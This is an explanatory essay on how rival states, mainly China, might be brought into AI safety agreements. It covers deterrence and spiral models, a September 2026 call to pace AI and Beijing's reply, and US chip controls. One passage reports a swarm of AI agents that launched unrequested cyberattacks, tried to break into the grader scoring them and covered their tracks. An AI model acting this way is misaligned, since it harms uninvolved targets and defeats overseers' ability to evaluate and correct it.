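# Diplomacy or confrontation: how to get rival states to join AI safety agreements

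## What it means for a rival to join, and how pressure or conciliation could work

In an AI safety agreement, governments promise one another to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, for instance by warning each other of accidents, testing powerful models or slowing their development. The United States and China build most of the leading models. So far they have only held talks, issued joint statements and planned a hotline for reporting incidents.

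People who want a stronger agreement disagree about how to bring rival states into it. A state's rival is one that competes with it for power and whose restraint it wants. China and America are rivals in this sense. Some people favor diplomacy, which means talks, invitations, reassurance and offers of benefit. They argue that calling a rival an enemy and cutting off its access to chips, models and trade destroys the cooperation an agreement needs. Others favor confrontation, which means hostile words, material penalties or threats. They argue that a rival accepts limits only under firm pressure. Most governments use some of each approach.

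No government can make AI safe by regulating only its own companies. A dangerous system built abroad can do harm at home, and fear of falling behind discourages governments from writing strict domestic rules. President Donald Trump has resisted stronger regulation, arguing that it could let China eclipse America, as ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

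*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts this fear into a formula. A country's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a number ψ, which measures how intense the rivalry is:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

Suppose both countries have a capability of 10 and ψ is 1, so that each has a security of 0. If one pauses to work on safety while the other advances to 12, the security of the country that paused falls to −2. If both pause, both stay at 0. But neither can count on the other to pause, so both race and do less safety work than would be best for the two together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

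The formula counts only relative strength, and the paper treats the danger of AI escaping human purposes as more distant than defeat by a rival. If that danger is given more weight, the incentives change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and that China is not obviously running one, at least in public. The two sides of the debate therefore also disagree about how much a rival wants to race.

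### Five steps of joining

Joining can mean any of five steps, from weakest to strongest:

1. Talking. Officials meet to discuss the risks of AI and commit to nothing.
2. Signing a statement. Governments put their names to shared principles.
3. Sharing warnings. Two governments set up an incident channel, an agreed line through which they warn each other of serious AI incidents.
4. Accepting binding limits. Each government undertakes to restrain its own developers. One possible limit is pacing: deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up.
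5. Accepting verified limits. Each side also gets the means to check that the other keeps the agreement, for example by inspecting data centres. This is verification.

In November 2023, the United States, China and other countries signed a statement, the Bletchley Declaration, at a British summit. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), its binding commitment was to meet again, and great-power rivalry reduces ambitious proposals to such small pledges. The United States and China moved towards sharing warnings in September 2026. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that they would create a communication mechanism for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November.

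These steps cost a government very different things. Talking costs it a few days of officials' time. Binding limits may cost it a technological lead, and verified limits cost it secrecy as well, since foreigners learn what its computers are doing. A tactic can therefore achieve a weak step and block a strong one. The threat of a tariff may bring a rival to the table, because attending is a cheap way to make the threat go away. The same threat gives the rival a reason to keep inspectors from the threatening country out of its data centres. Conciliation can fail in a similar way, if a friendly summit yields a statement and the host has meanwhile given away the leverage it needed for anything more. (Leverage is the ability to make refusal costly or agreement rewarding for the other side.)

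Verification also affects whether an agreement lasts. Each side may be tempted to cheat if the better chance of winning the race seems to outweigh the added risk of catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of using chips to enforce agreements, points out that a side that detects cheating can abandon the deal at once. The cheater then gets only a short head start. If nobody can check compliance, the head start might last for years.

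### Words, penalties and threats of force

Confrontation covers three kinds of act that often occur together and work differently.

Enemy framing means publicly describing a rival as a danger or an adversary. It can change how the rival judges the speaker's intentions and how much a compromise would hurt leaders on both sides politically at home, but it takes nothing from the rival.

Material penalties, such as embargoes and boycotts, take something away from a rival. An embargo is a government ban on selling certain goods to a country, and export controls are the licensing rules that carry it out. A boycott is a refusal to buy or use a country's products, such as its AI models. A government can impose penalties while speaking warmly to its rival. Trump was, in Wu's account, "remarkably warm" to Chinese leader Xi Jinping at their September 2026 summit, while American-led restrictions still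 kept the most advanced AI chips out of China.

Threats of force put the rival's machines or territory at risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a possible future in which states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, on the model of nuclear deterrence.

Beijing's angry reply to an American call for a slowdown in September 2026 followed an essay that supported both chip restrictions and cooperation. The anger alone does not show which part provoked it, so critics can easily blame whichever part they already disliked. In survey experiments, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence that provocation exists and weaker evidence that it works through honour, vengeance and concern for reputation. Those motives suggest that an insult could do damage even when the target loses nothing material, though survey answers are limited evidence of how a government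 would decide.

Using any threat to make a rival join is also difficult because of the kind of demand it involves. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from what he called compellence. Deterrence aims to stop an adversary from starting something. The threatener sets a limit and waits, indefinitely if the threat works. Compellence aims to make the adversary act, and it needs a deadline, because without one the adversary can keep putting off compliance. It also needs a definite demand. "Stop where you are" is clear, but Schelling called "Cooperate" inexact and open-ended. A government told to cooperate on AI safety cannot tell when it has done enough.

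Compliance is also more humiliating under compellence than under deterrence. A state that refrains from an attack can say it never meant to attack. Schelling noted that when President Kennedy sent the navy in 1962, the Soviet Union could not claim it had already been about to remove its missiles from Cuba. Threatening a state into joining an AI agreement is compellence, and hostile speeches beforehand make signing look more like surrender.

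### Two models of how a rival responds

An older dispute about why states fight underlies this one. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) described how even peaceful countries can threaten each other, because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, so Germany had reason to worry about it whatever the British intended.

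AI may produce a severe form of this security dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an American superintelligence would permanently undermine China's security, and that a state falling behind might feel justified in striking first. Even an American programme with purely defensive aims would raise the same fear.

Jervis set out two opposite accounts of how such tensions turn into war, and restated them in *War and Misperception* (1988). In the deterrence model, the danger comes from an aggressive state that underestimates the resolve of the states resisting it. Their concessions convince the aggressor that threats work, so it demands more and may ignore the final warning. British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler's grievances were limited and partly legitimate, and tried to address them.

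In the spiral model, two states have differences they could settle, but each wrongly sees the other as a threat. One punishes the other, expecting better behaviour. The other, frightened or angry, arms itself and hardens its position, and the first concludes that the punishment was too mild. In 1950, as American troops advanced through Korea towards the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson was confident that China understood it was in no danger. China entered the war, and American leaders, still believing they had given it no cause for alarm, blamed the intervention on unremitting hostility.

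A spiral can occur without a misunderstanding. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals*, a set of teaching notes, describes a kind in which a state takes measures for its own safety knowing that they threaten others. More frequent talks would not end such a spiral, because there is no false belief to correct. The state would have to change the measures that threaten others.

The two models recommend opposite policies, and Jervis observed that the quarrel between their supporters is mostly a disagreement about the particular rival's intentions. So what would a government have to know? Course notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, offer a useful list:

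- Does the rival have large aims beyond those it declares, and does it know that it does? A conscious aggressor reads concessions as weakness. A state that sincerely believes itself the injured party may react to firmness as an outrage.
- Are its claims legitimate, and does it think they are? Giving way to a claim that both sides know to be baseless sets a wider precedent.
- How strong is it? A strong state is more likely to credit a concession to its own threats.
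- Would the thing it wants make it stronger in the next dispute?

The last item is a problem for AI because advanced chips add to a country's power to build further AI, which makes them a riskier concession than, say, lower tariffs on farm goods. By the notes' criteria, China's strength is also a reason for caution about concessions. The items on aims and self-image could favor concessions, but they are the hardest to settle.

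A rival's intentions may stay unclear even after the archives open. Leaders also keep their view of a rival despite contrary evidence, and they misjudge what it values. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis gives the example of Theodore Roosevelt, who warned the factions in a Cuban conflict that he would send troops if they raided American property. Both factions thought intervention would help them, so both began harassing Americans. Research also gives little guidance on when each model prevails, according to Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about current events.

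Jervis advised choosing policies that would not fail disastrously if the guess about the rival proved wrong. In practice, that means combining firmness and threats with reassurance and a credible willingness to consider the rival's interests. He added that neither policymakers nor academics had fully worked out how to do this.

### A worked example

Firmness and reassurance can help or undo each other, as a simple example shows. Suppose a rival is deciding whether to accept limits on its AI. Joining is worth 6 if the other side keeps the deal and 1 if the other side cheats. Staying out is worth 7, because the rival can advance while others hold back. These numbers matter only in comparison with each other.

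The rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the other side will cheat. Joining is then worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5. That is less than 7, so the rival stays out.

Now the other side announces a penalty that applies only while the rival stays outside the agreement. The penalty reduces the value of staying out by 3, to 4. Joining is still worth 5, so the rival joins. The table also shows two ways the same penalty can fail.

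| Situation | Value of joining | Value of staying out | The rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, 20% fear of cheating | 5 | 7 | stays out |
| Penalty of 3 for staying out only | 5 | 4 | joins |
| Penalty of 3 whether it joins or not | 2 | 4 | stays out |
| Penalty of 3 for staying out only, but fear rises to 60% | 3 | 4 | stays out |

If the penalty applies whether or not the rival joins, it lowers both values equally and the original gap of 2 remains. In the last row, the penalty applies only if the rival stays out, but the rival has come to see the country imposing it as hostile and expects a 60% chance of being cheated, so joining is worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. The tipping point is a 40% expected chance of being cheated, at which joining and staying out are both worth 4.

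A larger penalty for staying out may not persuade the rival to join. If the rival's fear of being cheated stays at 20%, any penalty above 2 is enough. If each point of penalty also adds ten percentage points of fear, the penalty has to exceed 4. If each point adds twenty, joining loses value as fast as staying out does, and the rival stays out until it is certain of being cheated. After that, only a penalty above 6 would make it join, and it would sign fully expecting the other side to break the deal.

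Both failures have happened in disputes over nuclear weapons. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a 2025 book on such disputes, cites counts in which American threats succeeded between 18 and 31 per cent of the time. It argues that scholars have paid too little attention to whether the target believes it can avoid punishment by complying. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." He saw no way to end the sanctions and chose defiance. In the 1980s South Africa's government expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if it gave up its nuclear bombs.

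The same work explains how a conditional penalty can look unconditional to its target. A target often faces several demands at once, and meeting one leaves the rest. It may face several countries, any of which can keep punishing it after the others stop. It may also fear that a concession will expose another misdeed and bring new threats. The coercing state can address these problems by tying each penalty to a single demand, controlling other potential punishers, and disclosing to the target what it has already found out.

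That book also has a name for the rising fear in the table's last row, the assurance dilemma. The steps a government takes to make its threat believable make its promise of restraint less believable. After the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, Libya's leader Muammar Qaddafi had good reason to take Western threats seriously. He asked for assurances that he would not be attacked after disarming, and gave up his weapons programme only once he had some. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that powerful states suffer most from this problem and need a reputation for restraint to offset it. In a survey experiment that supported this argument, a representative sample of Americans considered a hypothetical dispute with China. The experiment tested how American citizens react to coercion, and Chinese officials may react differently.

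The promise in question is coercive assurance, which says that no harm will follow if the target complies. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes this from general reassurance, "I mean you no harm". A government can sincerely threaten a rival and still offer coercive assurance.

Diplomacy changes other numbers in the example. An offer worth 3 to a rival that joins raises the value of joining from 5 to 8, which is more than the 7 it gets from staying out, even without a penalty. Inspection lowers the fear of cheating. Jervis noted in 1978 that dividing one large bargain into small exchanges does too, because neither side loses much if the other defects. But a rival that sees how badly the other side wants a deal can hold out for a better offer, and some benefits would strengthen the rival for a later contest. With these numbers, trust alone is not enough,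 since even a rival with no fear of cheating gets 6 from joining and 7 from staying out.

That conclusion depends entirely on staying out being worth 7 to the rival. If it were worth 5.5, the rival would prefer a deal that both sides kept, and only fear would hold it back. Reducing that fear below 10% would be enough to get it to join without any penalty, while a threat that raised the fear could wreck an agreement both sides wanted. The deterrence model fits a rival that values staying out at 7, and the spiral model fits one that values it at 5.5. Outsiders cannot infer this value from a rival's speeches, because a state may gain in bargaining by pretending that it is happy outside.

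### Four questions for any case

What outsiders can do is look at how rivals have behaved under pressure, and put the same four questions to each case.

A penalty is conditional only if the rival has reason to believe that joining would end it. A penalty that would have continued regardless is weak evidence of what a conditional one could achieve.

Governments often make threats and offers at the same time, and their supporters afterwards credit whichever one they favoured. If a rival joined while facing both a threat and an offer, the case cannot show that the threat would have worked alone.

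When each side could check the other's compliance, both feared cheating less, and the same pressure had less resistance to overcome. A promise that nobody could check may also have been easy to make, so it matters which of the five steps the rival took.

A state under pressure may change its policy for other reasons, such as new leaders, a war, an economic crisis or a new technology. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons after years of sanctions, but *When Do Threats Work?* attributes the decision to the white government's unwillingness to leave the weapons to a Black-majority successor. Other causes can also explain cases where pressure seems to have backfired. Hostility between the United States and Japan grew through the 1930s, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months after the American oil embargo of 1941. Although this resembles a spiral, Jervis judges that the threats mostly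 revealed an existing conflict, in which Japan would risk defeat rather than give up dominating China and the United States would fight rather than allow that.

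## The September 2026 call to slow AI and Beijing's reply

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the industry to slow down. He called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. He also wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. Two days later China's foreign ministry criticised the essay, and a state newspaper called it a "Cold War script".

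Amodei holds no public office, and his essay did not itself impose any penalty on China. If it damaged cooperation, the damage came from how it described China and the penalties it recommended. The episode is therefore about as close as recent events come to a test of how enemy framing affects cooperation, although the essay contained both the framing and the recommended penalties, so their effects are hard to separate.

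### What prompted the essay

In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, several Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already said that safety might require deliberately slower development (Sheehan and Zhuang, *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, 2026). The employees signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for tools to pace automated AI development, the use of AI to build more AI. By mid-September it had nearly 1,400 signatures (Leicht and Singer, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, 2026). Singer stressed that companies that distrust each other need a way to prove they are keeping their promises, and that the science of doing this is young.

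Amodei had previously thought a slowdown impossible. In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, an introduction to a French translation of the essay, Puel (2026) notes that in January 2026 Amodei called AI an existential risk but argued that autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down. In the week before the essay appeared, Anthropic employees warned publicly that AI's current course could end in human extinction.

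Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. He wrote that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for on targets unrelated to their task. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The swarm also tried to break into the "grader", the system that scored its performance. Puel adds that the agents covered their tracks.

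The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but they are good evidence that agents can behave this way. Amodei feared a more capable swarm with the same inclinations. He thought that within six to twelve months one might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His timetable depends on AI continuing to improve as fast as he expected.

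### The three steps

Pacing, as Amodei used the word, does not mean halting the training of models. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought the idea had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. By 2026 he believed that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

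1. Embedded evaluators. Each leading company gives outside experts the kind of continuing access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes such coordination difficult.
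3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to working with the evaluators, without waiting for competitors, and had begun doing so by the time of Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The global step was much less developed. It was an aim for governments to pursue, with no specific offer for China to accept or refuse.

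### How a lead limits a slowdown

Amodei argued that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows, because otherwise those projects would pull ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes him as saying that the Chinese projects would then run the risks of losing control that American companies were "carefully preventing". If they got through those unharmed, he said, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Amodei said he was agreeing here with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

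To illustrate the constraint with invented figures, suppose American companies are nine months ahead and Chinese companies do not slow down. The Americans can then give up nine months before they lose the lead, which is less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. If chip controls set the Chinese companies back by another six months, the Americans can give up fifteen. If China also agrees to slow down, the size of the lead no longer limits how much time the Americans can give up.

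Amodei therefore wanted both restrictions on China and cooperation with it. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*) and to crack down on chip smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted to stop unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's outputs). But he also wrote, in a passage ABC News quoted, that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

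The two halves fit together from an American point of view but look different from Beijing. In the first two versions of the example, China stays behind until the Americans have used up their lead, and the controls prolong that period. Amodei also did not present the controls as something China could end by joining. In his November essay, he described the global step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". His purpose was to protect the American lead, which the controls could do even if they persuaded nobody in Beijing.

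### What Beijing said

At a regular briefing on 14 September, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the calls by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk to slow AI. The reporter mentioned Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Guo answered that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI that benefits everyone. He added that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would serve nobody's interest, according to *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua.

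The Chinese wording is slightly different. In a Chinese report for Xinhua, *Foreign Ministry: Spreading AI Threat Narratives Serves No One's Interest*, Wu Mengtong and Cao Jiayue (2026) quote Guo as objecting to "spreading various threat narratives". "Fear-mongering" sounds like a dismissal of AI's dangers, but a "threat narrative" could also be the story that China is a threat, which was part of the question Guo was answering. Neither version of his reply mentions chips or the merits of slowing down. Leicht and Singer wrote the next day that Beijing had rejected a slowdown, which is more than Guo had said.

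Reports conflict about what the commerce ministry was responding to. Stan, relying on the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, wrote that the ministry took the essay as more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony". But ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), which summarises Global Times coverage, says the ministry was responding to American allegations that Chinese companies had distilled American models on an industrial scale. The second version seems more likely, since the two governments were already arguing about distillation. If it is right, the ministry's remark is not evidence of how Beijing received the essay.

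The Global Times was much harsher than Guo. Its editorial said the essay looked like a rational statement about safety but was really a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The phrase had already appeared in the Western press in June, when The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* applied it to an earlier essay by Amodei that described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies.

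Sheehan and Zhuang summarise the later editorials in the Global Times and in China Daily, a state newspaper for foreign readers. Both newspapers described a two-stage plan to hold Chinese companies back with export controls, then use the resulting lead to build a global safety regime without China. They also accused American companies of smearing China to justify heavy spending and rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

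The Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers, whose views Stan reports. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology policy commentator, called the proposal inappropriate, groundless and hostile. He said Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while seeking to restrict its chips, computing power and models and to widen the American lead. Liu Shaoshan, of an AI and robotics institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

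Xiao Qian, who studies international AI governance at Tsinghua University, noted that China's open-source models compete commercially with Anthropic's. Developers can download and run these models themselves, often for much less than an American company charges. Limits on China's access to chips and on distillation would therefore help Anthropic commercially, whether or not they improved safety.

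Some Americans had the same suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, and he questioned whether the industry should police itself. In China, engineers shared officials' distrust. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read post of 13 September by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone. He also felt unable to leave the race, because other companies would build the same systems without him.

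When a rival sees that a company would gain from a proposal, it has less reason to believe what the company says about danger. A commercial motive does not make Amodei's warnings false, and Anthropic had accepted evaluators before its competitors did. But softer language about China would not remove the rival's doubt, so a different messenger might be needed.

### The argument that the wording defeats the proposal

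Amodei had called China "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), the freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argued that it was unrealistic to expect a country to negotiate after hearing itself described like that. He accepted that the case for export controls might be sound, but objected to leading with it in an invitation to cooperate. He wrote that doing so risked giving up political room for manoeuvre in exchange for material leverage.

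Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, added that Amodei had implied, without evidence, that people in China do not care about losing control of AI. In a television interview after the essay, Amodei said the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI in making biological weapons for terrorists. "Even the Chinese don't want that," he said. Shultz objected to the word "even". If Chinese officials do worry about losing control of AI, a speaker who assumes they don't gives up the best available basis for a deal.

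The critics' best evidence is the difference between China's responses to the summer calls for a slowdown and to the September essay. Sheehan and Zhuang found that the calls in June and July received some coverage in the Chinese press but prompted no official statements and no major policy debate. The September essay drew a reply from the foreign ministry within two days. The official pushback overwhelmingly concerned how Amodei and others talk about China, and only lightly addressed pacing. Sheehan and Zhuang think this was predictable, because when someone combines a technology proposal with an attack on the Communist Party, the party will respond to the attack.

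The comparison is imperfect because the essay differed from the summer's statements in several other ways. It asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, and Altman and Musk endorsed it over the same weekend. It also appeared shortly before a summit where AI was likely to be on the agenda, when Chinese spokespeople could expect questions about it. Any of these might have prompted a reply even without the phrase "grave danger". Beijing's silence in the summer also does not show agreement, since a government can ignore a proposal it has no intention of accepting.

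### Replies to the critics

One reply is that Amodei's description may be accurate. Several of his critics partly accept it. Bauschard agreed that America could not simply stop while China continued and that democracies need enough strength to defend themselves. Shultz did not dispute that the Chinese government uses AI for censorship and surveillance. He complained that Amodei spoke of future Chinese military dominance while the American military was already using AI in war.

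Bauschard doubted that a lead in AI would necessarily bring domination. A country may have the best model on some test and still lack the factories, energy and trained people to turn it into military power. The same doubt applies to Amodei's plan, which would let American companies slow down only by the length of their lead. Somebody would have to measure that lead, and the result would depend on whether they looked at test scores, cyberattack, robotics or the number of factories using AI.

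Falcucci asked how much emphasis on the threat is useful, setting aside the question of accuracy. He suggested that the two sides talk about dangers they share, as America and the Soviet Union did in their arms talks. He thought it might be easier to agree on what everyone stands to lose than on what each side stands to gain.

A defender of Amodei can answer that he was also addressing democracies, whose laws and government support his plan needs. In those countries, a common objection to any slowdown is that China will win. ABC News reported that President Trump had repeatedly said the nation that leads in AI "wins". An advocate cannot answer that objection without mentioning China. One answer is the rule that America should slow down only within its lead, which is hard to explain without saying why a Chinese lead would be bad.

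In the first few days, there was little sign that the tough language had won over the people it was meant for. Leicht said on 15 September that Trump had shown no interest in the plan and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, took Trump's side the next day. Someone who thinks any slowdown helps China will see even a promise to slow down a little as a concession. That objection weakens if Chinese companies run into the same safety problems and have to slow down too, a possibility Singer raised. By November the White House had issued an accord on superintelligence that, in Amodei's words, "advocated similar steps" to embedded evaluators. Amodei's essay may have contributed to the accord, but so may the incidents that prompted him to write it.

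Another reply is that Beijing would object to the controls however politely Americans described them. Much of the Chinese criticism supports this. Xiang complained about restrictions on chips and computing power, and the Global Times about containment. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. If so, Amodei's plan would fail even if it were worded courteously, because China would still object to its terms. Bauschard, citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, warns that if Beijing believed American companies were about to reach human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. Tactful speeches would do little to reduce that fear, because it would come from the size of the American lead.

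A government could also keep the chip controls and drop the adversarial tone, much as Trump did at the September summit. That would avoid needless insult, but it would not satisfy the Chinese government, which objects to the controls themselves.

### Survey evidence on enemy framing

To support his argument, Falcucci wrote that a study had shown that describing adversaries negatively makes the public more resistant to cooperating with them against common threats. He did not give the study's title, sample or effect size, so the claim offers only limited support.

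Even if the finding is sound, it concerns the public that hears the negative description, not the government being described. It suggests that American and allied voters who hear China called a grave danger may oppose a deal with China. Hostile language could therefore prevent an agreement even if Beijing took no offence, which weakens the defence that such language helps to persuade allied publics. The same sentence might make voters more willing to support chip controls but less willing to support the agreement that the controls were meant to make possible.

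Falcucci acknowledged that the study was about the public, not leaders. How far the result extends to leaders depends on the step a government is considering. A treaty with binding limits would need the consent of the American Senate, so hostile voters could block it. A president can agree to an incident channel without a vote, even if most citizens dislike the other country. China's leaders do not face competitive national elections, and the state has far more control over what the public reads about a foreign proposal.

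The survey experiments on provocation by Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang offer evidence about confrontation, but their respondents had no decision to make. Government officials have intelligence reports, advisers and time to reconsider, and may use an insult in a speech without being angry about it. But they may also have reputations to defend in front of colleagues, which could make them more sensitive to insult than ordinary citizens.

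A better experiment would show Chinese policy specialists four versions of the same slowdown proposal, with or without the hostile description of China and with or without the chip controls. Comparing their answers would separate the effect of the description from the effect of the controls, which the September essay combined.

### What China did afterwards

The day after Guo's briefing, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told an annual security conference in Beijing that China and the United States "should go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing, ABC News reported. Cui no longer held office, but former ambassadors with ties to the government rarely contradict it at such events. Xi went to Washington the following week as planned, and the two governments agreed there to create a channel for AI incidents and hold further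 talks. Amodei welcomed the channel in a footnote to his November essay.

China's language hardened in September, but its visible conduct moved slightly towards cooperation. This counts against the claim that a rival will refuse to deal at all if a prominent American frames it as an enemy. It is weaker evidence against a more careful version of the claim, because both governments had been preparing for the summit before the essay appeared, and an incident channel requires little of either side. Nobody offered China binding limits in September, so we can't know whether it would have refused them or whether the essay would have been the reason. Beijing may also have distinguished between a company executive and the American president, whose manner towards Xi was friendly.

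The way Amodei presented pacing may have made the idea harder to argue for in China. Sheehan and Zhuang found that by November much of China's technology and policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but had not rejected it. Many doubted Amodei's motives, while others doubted that the plan could work. In conversation, some influential people in Chinese AI policy said they were increasingly concerned about the most advanced systems and interested in pacing as one response. A Chinese official who agrees with them now has to argue for something that state newspapers have linked to American containment. However, these people might have been just as cautious in public if Amodei had never mentioned China.

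Leicht and Singer think Beijing's first reaction probably reflected the rivalry with America more than a settled view. They expect the decisive influence to be evidence of catastrophic risk in Chinese companies' own models, which could change Beijing's position. Amodei changed his mind in much the same way. In January he thought a slowdown was impossible, but by September, after the attacks by OpenAI's agents, he was asking for one.

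## The chip embargo and bans on Chinese AI models

By September 2026, when Chinese commentators attacked the US chip controls, they had been in force for almost four years. The United States had tightened them many times, but had also twice let Nvidia sell China stronger chips. It was also banning some Chinese AI models from government computers, and Anthropic had stopped serving Chinese-owned companies worldwide. Supporters of these measures argue that they protect an American lead, which would help Washington get China to accept safety rules. Critics say China is learning to do without American chips, so Washington has less to bargain with each year.

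### What Washington controls

Companies train and run leading AI models on thousands of specialised chips working together. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC makes them, mainly in Taiwan. American rules classify a chip largely by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800. Since October 2023, sellers have generally needed a licence to send China a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia then designed the H20 for Chinese customers with a TPP just under 2,400, low enough to fall below the limits.

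Washington also restricts the machines that make chips. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), written testimony to the Senate by Anthropic's head of national security, called these machines America's most durable leverage. A buyer can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but a full set of machines allows years of production and is extremely hard to copy. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and export restrictions keep them out of China. Chinese factories can still get some older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light.

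The rules also cover many goods made outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made chip needs an American licence if it was made with certain American technology, software or equipment. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so TSMC cannot make a powerful AI chip for a Chinese company without the American government's permission.

Some restrictions apply to particular companies. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, has been on the list since 2019, and SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, since 2020.

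### Tightening and loosening

| Date | What Washington did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines to make them | tighter |
| October 2023 | Added the slower chips that Nvidia had designed to get round the first rule | tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricted the fast memory that AI chips need and blacklisted 140 more organisations | tighter |
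| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | tighter |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | tighter |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule | looser |
| July 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 | looser |
| December 2025 | Agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 | looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips abroad and shipments to five more countries | tighter |

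The H200 was the larger concession to China. Its TPP is about the same as the H100's and nearly seven times the H20's. On 2 December 2025 Chhabra urged the Senate to resist pressure to export the chip. Six days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the revenue. Washington still bans sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, and an official memo repeated the ban in May 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

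The November 2026 rule addressed a large gap in earlier rules. American law covered the sale and movement of chips, so a Chinese company could often rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy at home. The gap had become a scandal by the time Washington acted. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that investigators suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

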